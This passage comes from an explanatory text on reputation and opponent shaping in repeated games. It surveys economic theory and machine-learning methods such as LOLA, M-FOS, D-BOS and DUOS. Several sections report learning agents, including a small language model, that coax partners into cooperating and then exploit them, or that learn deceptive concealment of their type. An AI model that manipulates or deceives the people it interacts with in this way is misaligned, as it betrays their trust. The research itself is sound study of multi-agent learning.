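(1 − γ) × (2γ⁶ + 2γ⁷ + 2γ⁸ + …) = 2γ⁶

| Discount factor γ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed average | 0.52 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.99 |

A planner that always defects can be sure of 1 point a round, so the guarantee is useful only if γ is above about 0.89. In each surprise, the planner gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. It therefore loses at most 6 points building the reputation, and in return it earns 1 point a round more than it would without trust. The loss does not grow with the length of the relationship, so it matters little to a very patient planner.

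The planner may actually give up less to build its reputation. Mailath considers equilibria in which nobody randomises, so partners know in which round an ordinary planner would first defect. A planner that cooperates in that round convinces them at once that it is the commitment type. It therefore loses out in only one round, the one in which it surprises them, and is guaranteed an average payoff of 2γ.

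The planner only has to know that its partners had enough initial doubt that it was an ordinary planner. It does not have to know when they will trust it or what they expect of ordinary planners. The guarantee holds even if partners consider many other types possible, such as one that cooperates only in even-numbered rounds, as long as they give some probability to the type that always cooperates.

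The result is about the planner's payoff and does not imply that the planner will always cooperate. If partners believed it would cooperate in slightly more than half of all rounds, they would still trust it, and it would earn almost 2.5 per round.

### When distrust hides the planner's conduct

In the example above, the planner can show partners that it cooperates even while they distrust it. A planner that is the trustee in the trust game often cannot do this, because it has nothing to return if investors send nothing. Investors then never see how it would have treated them, and their distrust can last indefinitely. Levine and Fudenberg say their result needs modifying when players do not move at the same time, since partners may be unable to tell different strategies apart.

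*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, a 2024 paper on games that the players' own actions can end, points out that the relationship may also end before the planner has gone through all the possible surprises. In an invented example where each of the six surprises has a one-in-four chance of ending the relationship for good, a planner that had to go through all six would have only an 18% chance of still being in the game afterwards.

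### Why reputations fade

So far, partners have seen exactly what the planner did, but often they see only a result, such as the quality of a meal, which depends partly on luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that when partners see only such results, an ordinary planner eventually loses any reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium in a single round, such as cooperation in the example above.

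Suppose cooperation leads to a good result 90% of the time and defection 60% of the time (invented figures). A planner has a reputation of 0.99, and partners expect an ordinary planner to defect. One bad result lowers the reputation only to 0.96, so the next partner still trusts the planner. Defecting once earns the planner 3 points instead of 2 and does little damage to its reputation.

An ordinary planner with a good reputation will sometimes defect. If partners expected it to cooperate every time, they would attribute any bad result to luck, so the planner would lose nothing by defecting and their expectation would be wrong. Because it sometimes defects, its results over time differ from those of a commitment type, and partners almost certainly learn what it is.

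This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the average payoff from the start of the game. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 rounds make up 63% of that average, so a planner can earn a high average from a reputation that later disappears. With the figures above, the planner can average at most 1.67 if partners know it is ordinary. If they think it might be a commitment type, a sufficiently patient planner is guaranteed an average of almost 2. When partners see every action, by contrast, a reputation can last forever, because a single defection would reveal the planner's type and end their trust.

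A lasting reputation needs some source of fresh doubt about the planner's type. Wolitzky describes a model in which the type may change in any round, as when a business changes hands. Even a small chance of such a change preserves the guarantee. Short memories can also help a reputation last. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2024) studies partners who see only how often the planner took each action in the last K rounds. In a class of games that includes many between buyers and sellers, a patient planner still secures roughly its commitment payoff, even if K is 1. Longer records don't necessarily help the partners, who can be sure of nearly their best possible payoff only if K is below a certain limit.

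### An honest mechanic with a bad reputation

A planner's concern for its reputation can also make it behave worse. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, show this with a mechanic who meets a new motorist in each round. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants the right repair as much as the motorist does, but a bad one replaces the engine every time. Motorists see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them.

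Suppose, again with invented figures, that the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one −2, and that 1% of mechanics are bad. If honest mechanics always make the right repair, they replace half of all engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Motorists stay away once the probability that the mechanic is bad is above two-thirds. Seven replacements in a row raise it to 56%, and an eighth would raise it to 72%.

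An honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row now gets a car that needs a new engine. Replacing that engine would end the mechanic's business. A useless tune-up would lose 2 points but prove that the mechanic is honest, because a bad mechanic never does one. If motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved honest, the tune-up is the better choice when γ is above 0.75, by the condition in *Lecture 10* of the same course (Wolitzky, 2024).

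The motorist can foresee this. A mechanic who does a tune-up whatever the car needs is worth −0.5 to the motorist on average, so the motorist stays away after seven replacements. The mechanic then has the same reason to do a useless tune-up after six, and so on back to the first customer. As a result, nobody ever hires the mechanic, although 99% of mechanics are honest. Without the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved honest, motorists may occasionally hire the mechanic, but an honest mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as γ approaches 1.

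Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find the same problem in other games where partners can stay away and every action that would attract them might look like a sign of a bad type. Reviews of earlier repairs would not solve it unless they were perfectly accurate. A small chance that the mechanic is a type that always makes the right repair would not solve it either, unless that type is much more common than the bad one. The honest mechanic has to show that it is not the bad type, and a useless tune-up shows this better than a correct engine replacement.

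Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss is avoidable when all the players have long-run objectives. A motorist who expects to return to the same mechanic may risk one bad repair to get good ones later.

### Keeping the same partner

A long-term partner may help the honest mechanic, but it weakens Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee. A partner that plays only once needs to predict only what the planner will do in that round, while a long-term partner also has to predict how the planner will react if the partner changes its own behaviour.

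Suppose the planner has cooperated for 50 rounds while the partner withheld trust. This is good evidence that the planner cooperates with a partner that withholds trust. But as Wolitzky explains, the partner may still suspect that the planner will turn on it as soon as it starts to trust. More cooperation from the planner does not remove this suspicion, because the partner has never tested it by trusting the planner.

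Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, shows that the guarantee survives, if the planner is patient enough, in games where the commitment that is best for the planner already holds the partner to the lowest payoff the planner can impose. The partner then risks nothing by responding to that commitment. This condition fits reputations for toughness better than reputations for cooperation. In the trust example, a partner that trusts a cooperative planner gets 3 points, but the planner could hold it to 1, so the partner has a lot to lose if it is wrong about the planner.

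Players can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a game in which each player gets 1 point if both choose a certain action and nothing otherwise. Each player may be a type that always chooses that action. If such types are unlikely enough and the players are equally patient, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing.

One remedy is for the planner to see the partner's actions only with some random error. The planner then sometimes rewards or punishes the partner for something it did not do, so the partner gradually sees every part of the planner's strategy and learns how the planner would react if the partner changed its behavior. Another remedy is a commitment type that punishes the partner for not responding. Tit-for-tat also ties the planner's conduct to the partner's, which may be part of why it can support cooperation between two long-lived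 players in the 1982 model.

### Slow trust and planned betrayal

A series of short-term partners can also learn too slowly for a reputation to be worth building. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) considers buyers who see all earlier buyers' choices but only the seller's last K actions. No matter how patient the seller is or how large K is, in some equilibria the seller earns no more than in the worst equilibrium of a single round.

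In one of Pei's examples, K is 1 and buyers start out distrustful. If the seller provided high quality in the previous round, the next buyer trusts it with a small probability. Once any buyer has trusted the seller, all later buyers do too. This lasting trust is worth so much to a patient seller that it is willing to provide high quality even if the probability of gaining it each round is tiny. With Pei's payoffs, a rough calculation gives a probability of about 5% at γ = 0.9 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99. Trust then takes about ten times as long to develop with the more patient seller, which cancels the advantage of its greater patience.

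Pei relates this to markets for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder in developing countries, where buyers have continued to distrust sellers. Giving each buyer a somewhat longer record of the seller's conduct would not rule out the bad equilibria. Inspecting a small share of products and certifying the good ones would rule them out, as long as nobody could forge the certificates or put them on bad products. Warning buyers only about bad products would not be enough.

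The models so far also assume a type that cooperates without being tempted to do otherwise. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) drops this assumption. All sellers gain from betraying a buyer who trusts them, but high effort costs some sellers less than others, and only the seller knows its cost. A seller gets 1 from low effort, 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is the cost, and nothing if the buyer stays away.

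Suppose that buyers trust the seller if they expect high effort at least half the time, and that the seller's cost of high effort, θ, is either 0.2 or 0.6. If buyers knew that θ was 0.6, even a very patient seller could get an average payoff of at most 0.4. Pei's results imply that if buyers don't know θ, the same seller gets about 0.62 in its best equilibrium. The low-cost seller gets 0.8 in either case.

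As long as buyers think the high-cost seller may have low costs, it gains by betraying them more often than the low-cost seller does. Each betrayal harms its reputation, so it sometimes provides high effort to rebuild it. In the seller's best equilibria, a seller whose cost is neither the highest nor the lowest possible provides high effort, in the long run, in exactly the share of transactions that buyers require, which would be half in this example. A planner that uses its reputation as profitably as possible may therefore betray its partners regularly, so a mixed record of good and bad conduct doesn't show that it has stopped planning.

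### Experiments with people and language models

Cooperation that collapses near the end of a game is only weak evidence for reputation building, because people who like cooperating until someone exploits them would produce the same pattern. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller therefore varied the two things the 1982 model depends on: whether players could build a reputation, and how likely they thought it was that their opponent was irrational or altruistic. The players' responses strongly supported the model's predictions. This is better evidence, because a general liking for cooperation would not explain these responses.

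The doubts that the theory requires are also realistic, since about 43% of second movers in the one-off trust game repaid trust with no reputation to protect. If partners believed that the same share of planners were committed to cooperation, and trusted whenever they thought cooperation was at least 50% likely, the bound would allow only one surprise. However, a person who repays trust once may not keep doing so when exploitation becomes more profitable.

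Researchers have studied language models in the role of the partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted counterparts. Before the game, each model read that a questionnaire had shown its counterpart to be cooperative or competitive, or that no information was available. The counterpart then followed either a generous strategy, which rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. The counterpart also had a face that showed emotions after each round.

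Three of the models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) could reason at length before answering. The table shows how often they cooperated on average.

| Counterpart | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reputation (cooperative or competitive) | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| Actual strategy (generous or extortionate) | 91.2% | 17.7% |

The stated reputation made a difference of about 20 percentage points, and the counterpart's actual behaviour more than 70. A planner facing such a partner would gain something from a good reputation, but much more from how it played. The facial expressions had no overall effect on these three models.

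The three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) differed more from one another. de Melo and colleagues compared them with people who had played the same game, using a statistic that shows how much of the variation in cooperation a factor accounts for, once the other factors are set aside. For stated reputation, the statistic was 0.66 in GPT-4o, about 0.15 in the other two models and 0.016 in people. Repeated runs of one model vary much less than different people do, so the same change in behaviour produces a larger statistic in a model. The figures therefore don't necessarily mean that reputation changed GPT-4o's behaviour forty times as much as it changed people's.

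The experiment tested how models respond to a reputation, not whether they plan to build one. The counterparts reacted to the previous round with fixed probabilities, so a model could affect their next move, but they had no beliefs about the model that it could change. Some of the models' explanations sound like planning. Gemini 3, for example, explained one cooperative move by saying that 19 rounds remained and that showing willingness to cooperate was worth the risk of a lower payoff. But such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

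The models differed most in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Against generous counterparts, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated with those that had a good reputation, and cooperated more often with the rest if their expressions were friendly. The 1982 model predicts that an ordinary planner will defect in the last round, as GPT-5.2 did. To find out whether GPT-5.2 had cooperated earlier to build a reputation, researchers would have to vary whether later partners could see what it had done.

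## Shaping a partner that is learning

In theories of reputation, the partner responds to what it believes about the planner. A partner can also respond without such beliefs, by repeating actions that were rewarded. Its latent state is then what it has learned, such as the weights of a neural network. The planner can influence this learning because its own actions help determine which of the partner's actions are rewarded. Machine-learning researchers call this opponent shaping and study it mainly with simulated agents that play many games in a row and adjust their policies between games.

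The usual partner in this research is a naive learner. After each game, it changes its policy slightly in the direction that would have raised its own payoff, assuming the planner's policy stays the same. Two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma typically end up defecting in every round.

To teach such a partner to cooperate, the planner has to make its own cooperation depend on the partner's. Suppose instead that the planner cooperates with probability p whatever the partner does. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), the partner averages 1 + p more points a round by defecting than by cooperating. The more often the planner cooperates, the more strongly the partner learns to defect.

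### LOLA as a case of the general formula

Sane and colleagues' general formula adds a shaping term to the direct effect of a change in the planner's policy. To calculate the shaping term, the planner needs to know the update rule for the partner's internal state, η.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the first method of this kind, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. In LOLA, η is the set of parameters of the partner's policy, and the planner assumes that the partner is a naive learner. Suppose each policy has a single parameter, θ₁ for the planner and θ₂ for the partner, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total payoffs. The partner's next parameter is

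θ₂′ = θ₂ + α ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where α is the size of its learning step. A small change in θ₁ therefore changes θ₂′ by α ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ times as much. Putting this into the general formula gives the direction in which the planner should change its own policy:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + α (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)(∂V₁/∂θ₂)

A naive learner follows only the first term. In the second term, the mixed derivative measures how much the planner's policy changes what the partner learns, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the planner gains from a change in the partner's policy.

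### One update by hand

As an invented example, suppose that the partner moves first in each round and cooperates with probability q. The planner always answers defection with defection, and it answers cooperation with cooperation with probability p. With the same payoffs as before, the expected payoffs per round are

V₁ = 1 + q(4 − 2p)

V₂ = 1 + q(3p − 1)

The partner learns to cooperate more if p is above one-third, and less if it is below.

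Let p = q = 0.5 and α = 0.2. The direct term is −2q = −1, because the planner loses 2 points by reciprocating whenever the partner cooperates. The mixed derivative is 3, and ∂V₁/∂q is 4 − 2p = 3, so the shaping term is 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8. The two terms add up to 0.8. With its own step size of 0.1, the planner raises p to 0.58, whereas a naive learner would lower it to 0.40.

The table shows what happens if the planner then keeps its new policy while the partner goes on learning.

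| Planner's update | New p | Payoff at first | After one learning step by the partner | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.40 | 2.60 | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| LOLA | 0.58 | 2.42 | 2.84 | 3.26 |

The LOLA planner loses 0.18 points a round at first, then gains 0.11, then 0.40. If each stage lasts equally long, it makes up its early loss during the third. Shaping therefore involves an initial loss, as the generous moves in earlier sections do, but the loss is spread over whole games while the partner's policy adapts.

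The choice also depends on how fast the partner learns. If α were below about 0.11, the direct term would outweigh the shaping term and the planner would reciprocate less. LOLA also ignores that as the partner cooperates more, the planner has more opportunities to exploit it and so gives up more by reciprocating. Counting this effect would reduce the sum from 0.8 to 0.6. Foerster and colleagues left it out to focus on the direction of the partner's learning, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restored it to make the method more stable.

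### What LOLA assumed, and how later methods avoided it

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores −1 for joint cooperation and −2 for joint defection. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Pairs of naive learners defected almost constantly and averaged −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and their policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners playing each other.

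These results required the planner to know the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the partner's actions in the Coin Game, where two players, each assigned a colour, collect coins of both colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Pairs of LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Taking coins indiscriminately would give 50%.

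*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the partner's learning rule. Its method, M-FOS, treats each game as a single move in a longer game. After every game, the planner chooses its policy for the next one, and it learns by trial and error which choices lead to the highest total reward over 100 games. In the simplest games, the planner is still given the partner's current policy.

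With the same payoffs, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner had become cooperative enough. It then alternated between outright defection and a policy that kept most of the gains for itself but left the partner some reason to cooperate. The early reciprocity built up cooperation that M-FOS later exploited, much as the patient trustees coaxed investors and then kept the money. Lu and colleagues also report that M-FOS clearly beat LOLA (−0.73 to −2.09), but they list the better result of two training methods. With the other method, the two scored almost the same.

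LOLA looks only one of the partner's learning steps ahead, and M-FOS only a fixed number of games. The planner in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead maximises its long-run average payoff per step, which depends on how the partner behaves once its learning has settled. Over an unlimited number of rounds, any finite early loss averages out to zero, so this planner would accept any temporary loss in exchange for a lasting improvement, however small. That makes sense only if the relationship lasts long enough for the improvement to make up for the loss.

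**Second derivatives.** The mixed derivative in LOLA is hard to estimate from samples of play, particularly for large networks. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) avoids it by using advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average in the same situation. For two players, the method replaces the planner's own advantage at time t, A₁, with

A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of the planner's earlier advantages) × A₂

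where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of shaping. Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the planner and +3 for the partner, and that βγ is 0.5. If the planner's earlier advantages add up to +1, the total is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the planner learns to cooperate more. If they add up to −1, the total is −2.5 and it learns to cooperate less. The planner thus learns to help a partner when the interaction has gone well and to hurt it when it has gone badly. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also shows that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form. The planner no longer needs the partner's learning step, but it still needs an estimate of what is good for the partner.

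This simpler calculation makes larger settings practical. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied it to a simulated economy in which, by default, five companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and three investors decide which companies to fund. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment achieved the highest total wealth in the comparison. However, the original simulation hardly contained a social dilemma, and even very strong incentives to reduce emissions didn't change how ordinary learners behaved, so Duque and colleagues made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective. Their result is evidence that shaping can work with more than two agents, but not that it would work under the simulation's original assumptions.

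*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that M-FOS produces biased estimates, which give too much weight to payoffs in the current game. Learning agents usually update their policies from a batch of games played in parallel, so one action by the planner has only a small effect on what the partner learns. That effect then carries over to every game in the batch.

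Suppose a planner plays 100 parallel games with the same partner. Defecting in one game gains the planner 2 points but makes the partner slightly less cooperative, so the planner later loses 0.05 points in each of the 100 games, for a net loss of 3 points. A planner that counts only the later loss in the game where it defected compares 2 with 0.05 and learns to defect. Meulemans and colleagues derived an update that correctly weights the immediate gain against the later losses, without needing second derivatives or access to the partner's parameters.

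They then trained the same kind of neural network with different updates, in groups that also contained naive learners. With their own update, the planners learned to cooperate with each other. With the M-FOS update, the whole group ended up defecting. They also tested a simplified game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and players can temporarily freeze each other. Their planner got a naive partner to do more of the cleaning and to freeze the planner less often. The partner still earned more than it did with planners trained by other methods.

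### Shaping beliefs instead of parameters

The general formula also covers partners that update a belief. Suppose that η is the probability b that the partner assigns to one of two possible planner types. If the planner changes its policy so that the logarithm of its action's probability under that type rises by a small amount x, and the probability under the other type stays the same, the partner's updated belief b′ rises by about

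b′(1 − b′)x

In the earlier example, a full investment raised the partner's belief that the planner was fair from 0.5 to 0.8. The factor b′(1 − b′) is then 0.16. At a belief of 0.99, the factor is about 0.01, so a partner that is nearly certain is very hard to influence.

Sane and colleagues use this derivative in a method called D-BOS. The planner works out how its actions will change other players' beliefs over the next k steps and estimates the value of those beliefs to itself. This requires no second derivatives, and a belief about a few possible types is much smaller than a network's weights. The method favours neither honesty nor deception, so the planner learns to reveal its type to some players and hide it from others, depending on which earns more reward.

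The table gives the planner's win rates in two games with hidden roles. In Avalon, two of the five players are spies. In Rescue-the-General, one team tries to rescue a general whom another wants to kill.

| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 34% | 10% |
| Fixed reward for deception | 24% | 5% |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead | 36% | 19% |
| D-BOS, 3 steps ahead | 42% | 21% |
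| D-BOS, 5 steps ahead | 41% | 7% |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead, separate estimate for each observer | 56% | not reported |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest gain is in the last row, where the planner separately estimated what each of the other players believed it could see. Looking further ahead did not always help, because errors in the planner's estimate of others' beliefs add up from step to step. All the players trained together, so the planner may have learned to influence these particular players and might do worse with others.

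### When both sides shape

LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false if the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. This can be disastrous in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses a little. In the version Lu and colleagues used, each player loses 100 points in a crash. A LOLA learner tends to drive straight to teach its partner to swerve, which works against most learners, but two LOLA learners averaged −85.96 points.

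A planner doesn't necessarily do better by expecting its partner to shape it too. Foerster and colleagues tried a planner that assumed its partner used LOLA. Against a LOLA learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the planner averaged −1.17 and its partner −1.14, while two ordinary LOLA learners averaged −1.04 each.

Meulemans and colleagues use extortion to explain why two LOLA learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Extortion is a strategy that rewards the partner for cooperating but keeps the larger share of the gains. A planner that meets a naive learner learns to extort it. When two such planners meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and with further training their extortion turns into cooperation. LOLA combines both influences because it models its partner as a naive learner that starts with the policy of the actual partner, which is another shaper. If the planner looks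 only a few learning steps ahead, the modeled partner stays close to the real one and the two planners learn to cooperate. If it looks many steps ahead, the modeled partner becomes an ordinary naive learner, so both planners try to extort each other and earn little.

Cooperation therefore depended on the group including an agent that could be exploited. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection because no agent could watch another learn, and so discover that its own behaviour made a difference. Groups that also included naive learners reached cooperation. Lu and colleagues had used a similar approach to get two M-FOS planners to cooperate. Each planner trained only with naive learners at first, then met the other planner increasingly often. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise reports that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners, while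 two M-FOS planners trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that no agent in the group has to be a naive learner in this sense. Their agents use neural networks that take in the whole history of a game. The weights change slowly between games and stay fixed during each one, but an agent can still adapt quickly to its partner within a game as the history grows, which is called in-context learning. The same agent can therefore be both the learner that others shape and the planner that shapes them.

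Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 points and the other player got −1. An agent played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, its partner followed a fixed policy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, as in the LOLA experiments. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

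Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. The first was a standard reinforcement-learning method called A2C, which makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. The second, which they developed themselves, trains a network to predict the actions, observations and payoffs in a game. To choose an action a, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the payoff Q(a). It then adjusts the network's own probability p(a):

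π(a) ∝ p(a) × e^(0.01 Q(a))

If one action's estimated payoff is 10 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by only about 11%, but the effect accumulates over 30 phases of playing and retraining. This second method involves planned influence in the sense used here, because the simulated partner reacts to the agent's actions.

Both methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training removed this result:

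- When agents knew from the start which fixed policy they faced, or that their partner was another learner, they ended up defecting against other learners. They no longer had to work out during the game how their partner behaved.
- When agents trained only with another learning agent, they also ended up defecting.

For the prediction-based method, the second change also replaced the games the network first trained on, so it doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners. But the A2C agents had no preliminary training and defected too, which suggests that the mix of partners made the difference.

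Weis and colleagues then tested the proposed explanation one step at a time. First, they trained an agent against only the fixed policies. It learned to identify each policy during the game and respond in the way that earned it the most points. Next, they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, which learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. In the prediction-based version, the new agent earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than joint cooperation would have yielded but more than its partner received. With A2C, it earned about 1.25.

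Finally, they paired two agents that had learned to extort. Within each game, each agent's pressure made the other more cooperative, and later training reinforced the change. The prediction-based agents became cooperative. The A2C agents also became more cooperative at first, but in some runs they went back to defecting. This is good evidence for the explanation, since each step produced the behaviour that the next one needed. However, it comes from small networks in a single game, and the last step was not reliable with A2C, the more standard method.

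Partway through the mixed training, the agents mostly defected once they had identified a partner whose fixed policy was unlike tit-for-tat. They had little reason to cooperate with such a partner, because doing so brings little cooperation later.

### Discovering a rule for learning

In the methods so far, either researchers write the rule for updating the planner's policy, or a trained network combines learning and playing. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced DUOS, which trains a network to update a separate policy. After every match of 20 rounds, the network takes the planner's own record of play and payoffs as input and outputs how much to raise or lower the probability of cooperation in each situation. After training, the network stays fixed and has no access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

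They trained it to earn as much as possible over 100 matches, starting each time from a random policy. Its partners were copies of itself, naive learners, and players that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. In later stages, they added partners trained to exploit it.

In tests of 50 matches with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, DUOS and its partner, a naive learner, both began by cooperating in about half of all rounds. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. DUOS's payoff per round had roughly doubled, while its partner's had halved.

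Lee and colleagues then repeated the runs with the planner using its *final* policy from the first match on. The naive learner now cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. This is unusually direct evidence of influence over time. The final policy exploits a cooperative partner but can't teach a partner to cooperate, so the learner in the original runs must have learned to cooperate from the planner's earlier policies.

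Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% at the end. This is weaker evidence that self-interest leads to cooperation, because when DUOS trained against copies of itself, Lee and colleagues gave each player the average of the two payoffs, so neither had a reason to exploit the other.

DUOS scored less than its partner in six of eight pairings in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, but it came first because the tournament counted total payoff, not margin of victory. It also had the highest average score across five games, though it did less well in some of them. In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER, another shaping method, kept driving straight and DUOS did not give way, so they crashed most of the time. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners.

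In the Coin Game, where a policy has to cover far more situations, the discovered rule was almost the same as ordinary learning and did not shape the partner. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the simpler form of rule they had to use there, which could only rescale or reverse an ordinary learning step. They left Advantage Alignment out of the tournament because their version of it failed to reproduce the original results.

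### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape another while both were training. Both models were copies of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), a small open model. Each read a description of the game and the result of the previous round, then gave its move as a single letter.

One copy was a naive learner that updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five episodes, so that its training reflected how the partner had changed in the meantime. The shaper's prompt also listed how often each outcome had occurred so far. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives the average payoffs per round.

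| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first game, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. The shaper got nearly as many points as it could, while its partner got much less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. During training, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally cut back slowly until it hardly cooperated. It had to cooperate for longer with partners that started out less cooperative,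 which meant giving up more points early on.

Surprisingly, the partner never learned to protect itself. This may be because a learner that almost always cooperates seldom tries defecting, so it has little chance to discover that defecting brings a higher reward. A partner that explored more might be harder to exploit in this way.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one of two naive learners a summary of earlier rounds in the same episode. In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, this gave that learner no advantage, so extra information alone does not explain the shaper's success. In Chicken, the better-informed learner usually did better at first, but it always did worse when the experimenters changed the labels for the partner's moves, which also changed the partner's starting behaviour. The shaper still outperformed its partner with those labels.

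The results concern one small model that could not negotiate or explain its moves. They are most relevant to models that keep training on data from their interactions, because a model with fixed weights can adapt only within its context. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains language models with Advantage Alignment, aiming to make them cooperative but hard to exploit.

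The last two rows of the table show cooperation, but for different reasons. In the stag hunt, two players get 4 points each if both hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 or 1, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Neither player wants to exploit the other, but each has to trust the other to join in. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag.

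In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for joint cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 points it could get by exploiting its partner. The partner's payoffs stayed the same, so the partner could still gain by defecting. The experiment shows that a shaper that prefers joint cooperation can teach it to a partner that would otherwise defect. With the original payoffs, the same method taught the partner to cooperate and then exploited it.

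## Influencing a partner whose reactions are unknown

The language model that shaped its partner in the previous section could practise on the same kind of learner over many games. But a planner often has only one relationship, and must learn how the partner reacts while already influencing them. A comparison with a case in which the planner knows the partner's reactions exactly shows most clearly how much harder this makes the problem.

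### Leading a partner whose rule is known

Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, consider two teammates who cannot communicate and always receive the same payoff. Each has three actions, and the table shows the team's payoff for each combination.

| | Partner plays b₀ | Partner plays b₁ | Partner plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays a₀ | 25 | 1 | 0 |
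| Planner plays a₁ | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Planner plays a₂ | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The planner and the partner have settled on a₀ and b₀, which earns 25 a round, although a₂ and b₂ would earn 40. The partner always chooses the best response to the planner's previous action, so it plays b₀ after a₀, b₁ after a₁, and b₂ after a₂.

The planner can jump straight to a₂ or go through a₁ first:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each later round |
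|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at a₀ | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Jump to a₂ | 0 (a₂, b₀) | 40 (a₂, b₂) | 40 |
| Go through a₁ | 10 (a₁, b₀) | 33 (a₂, b₁) | 40 |

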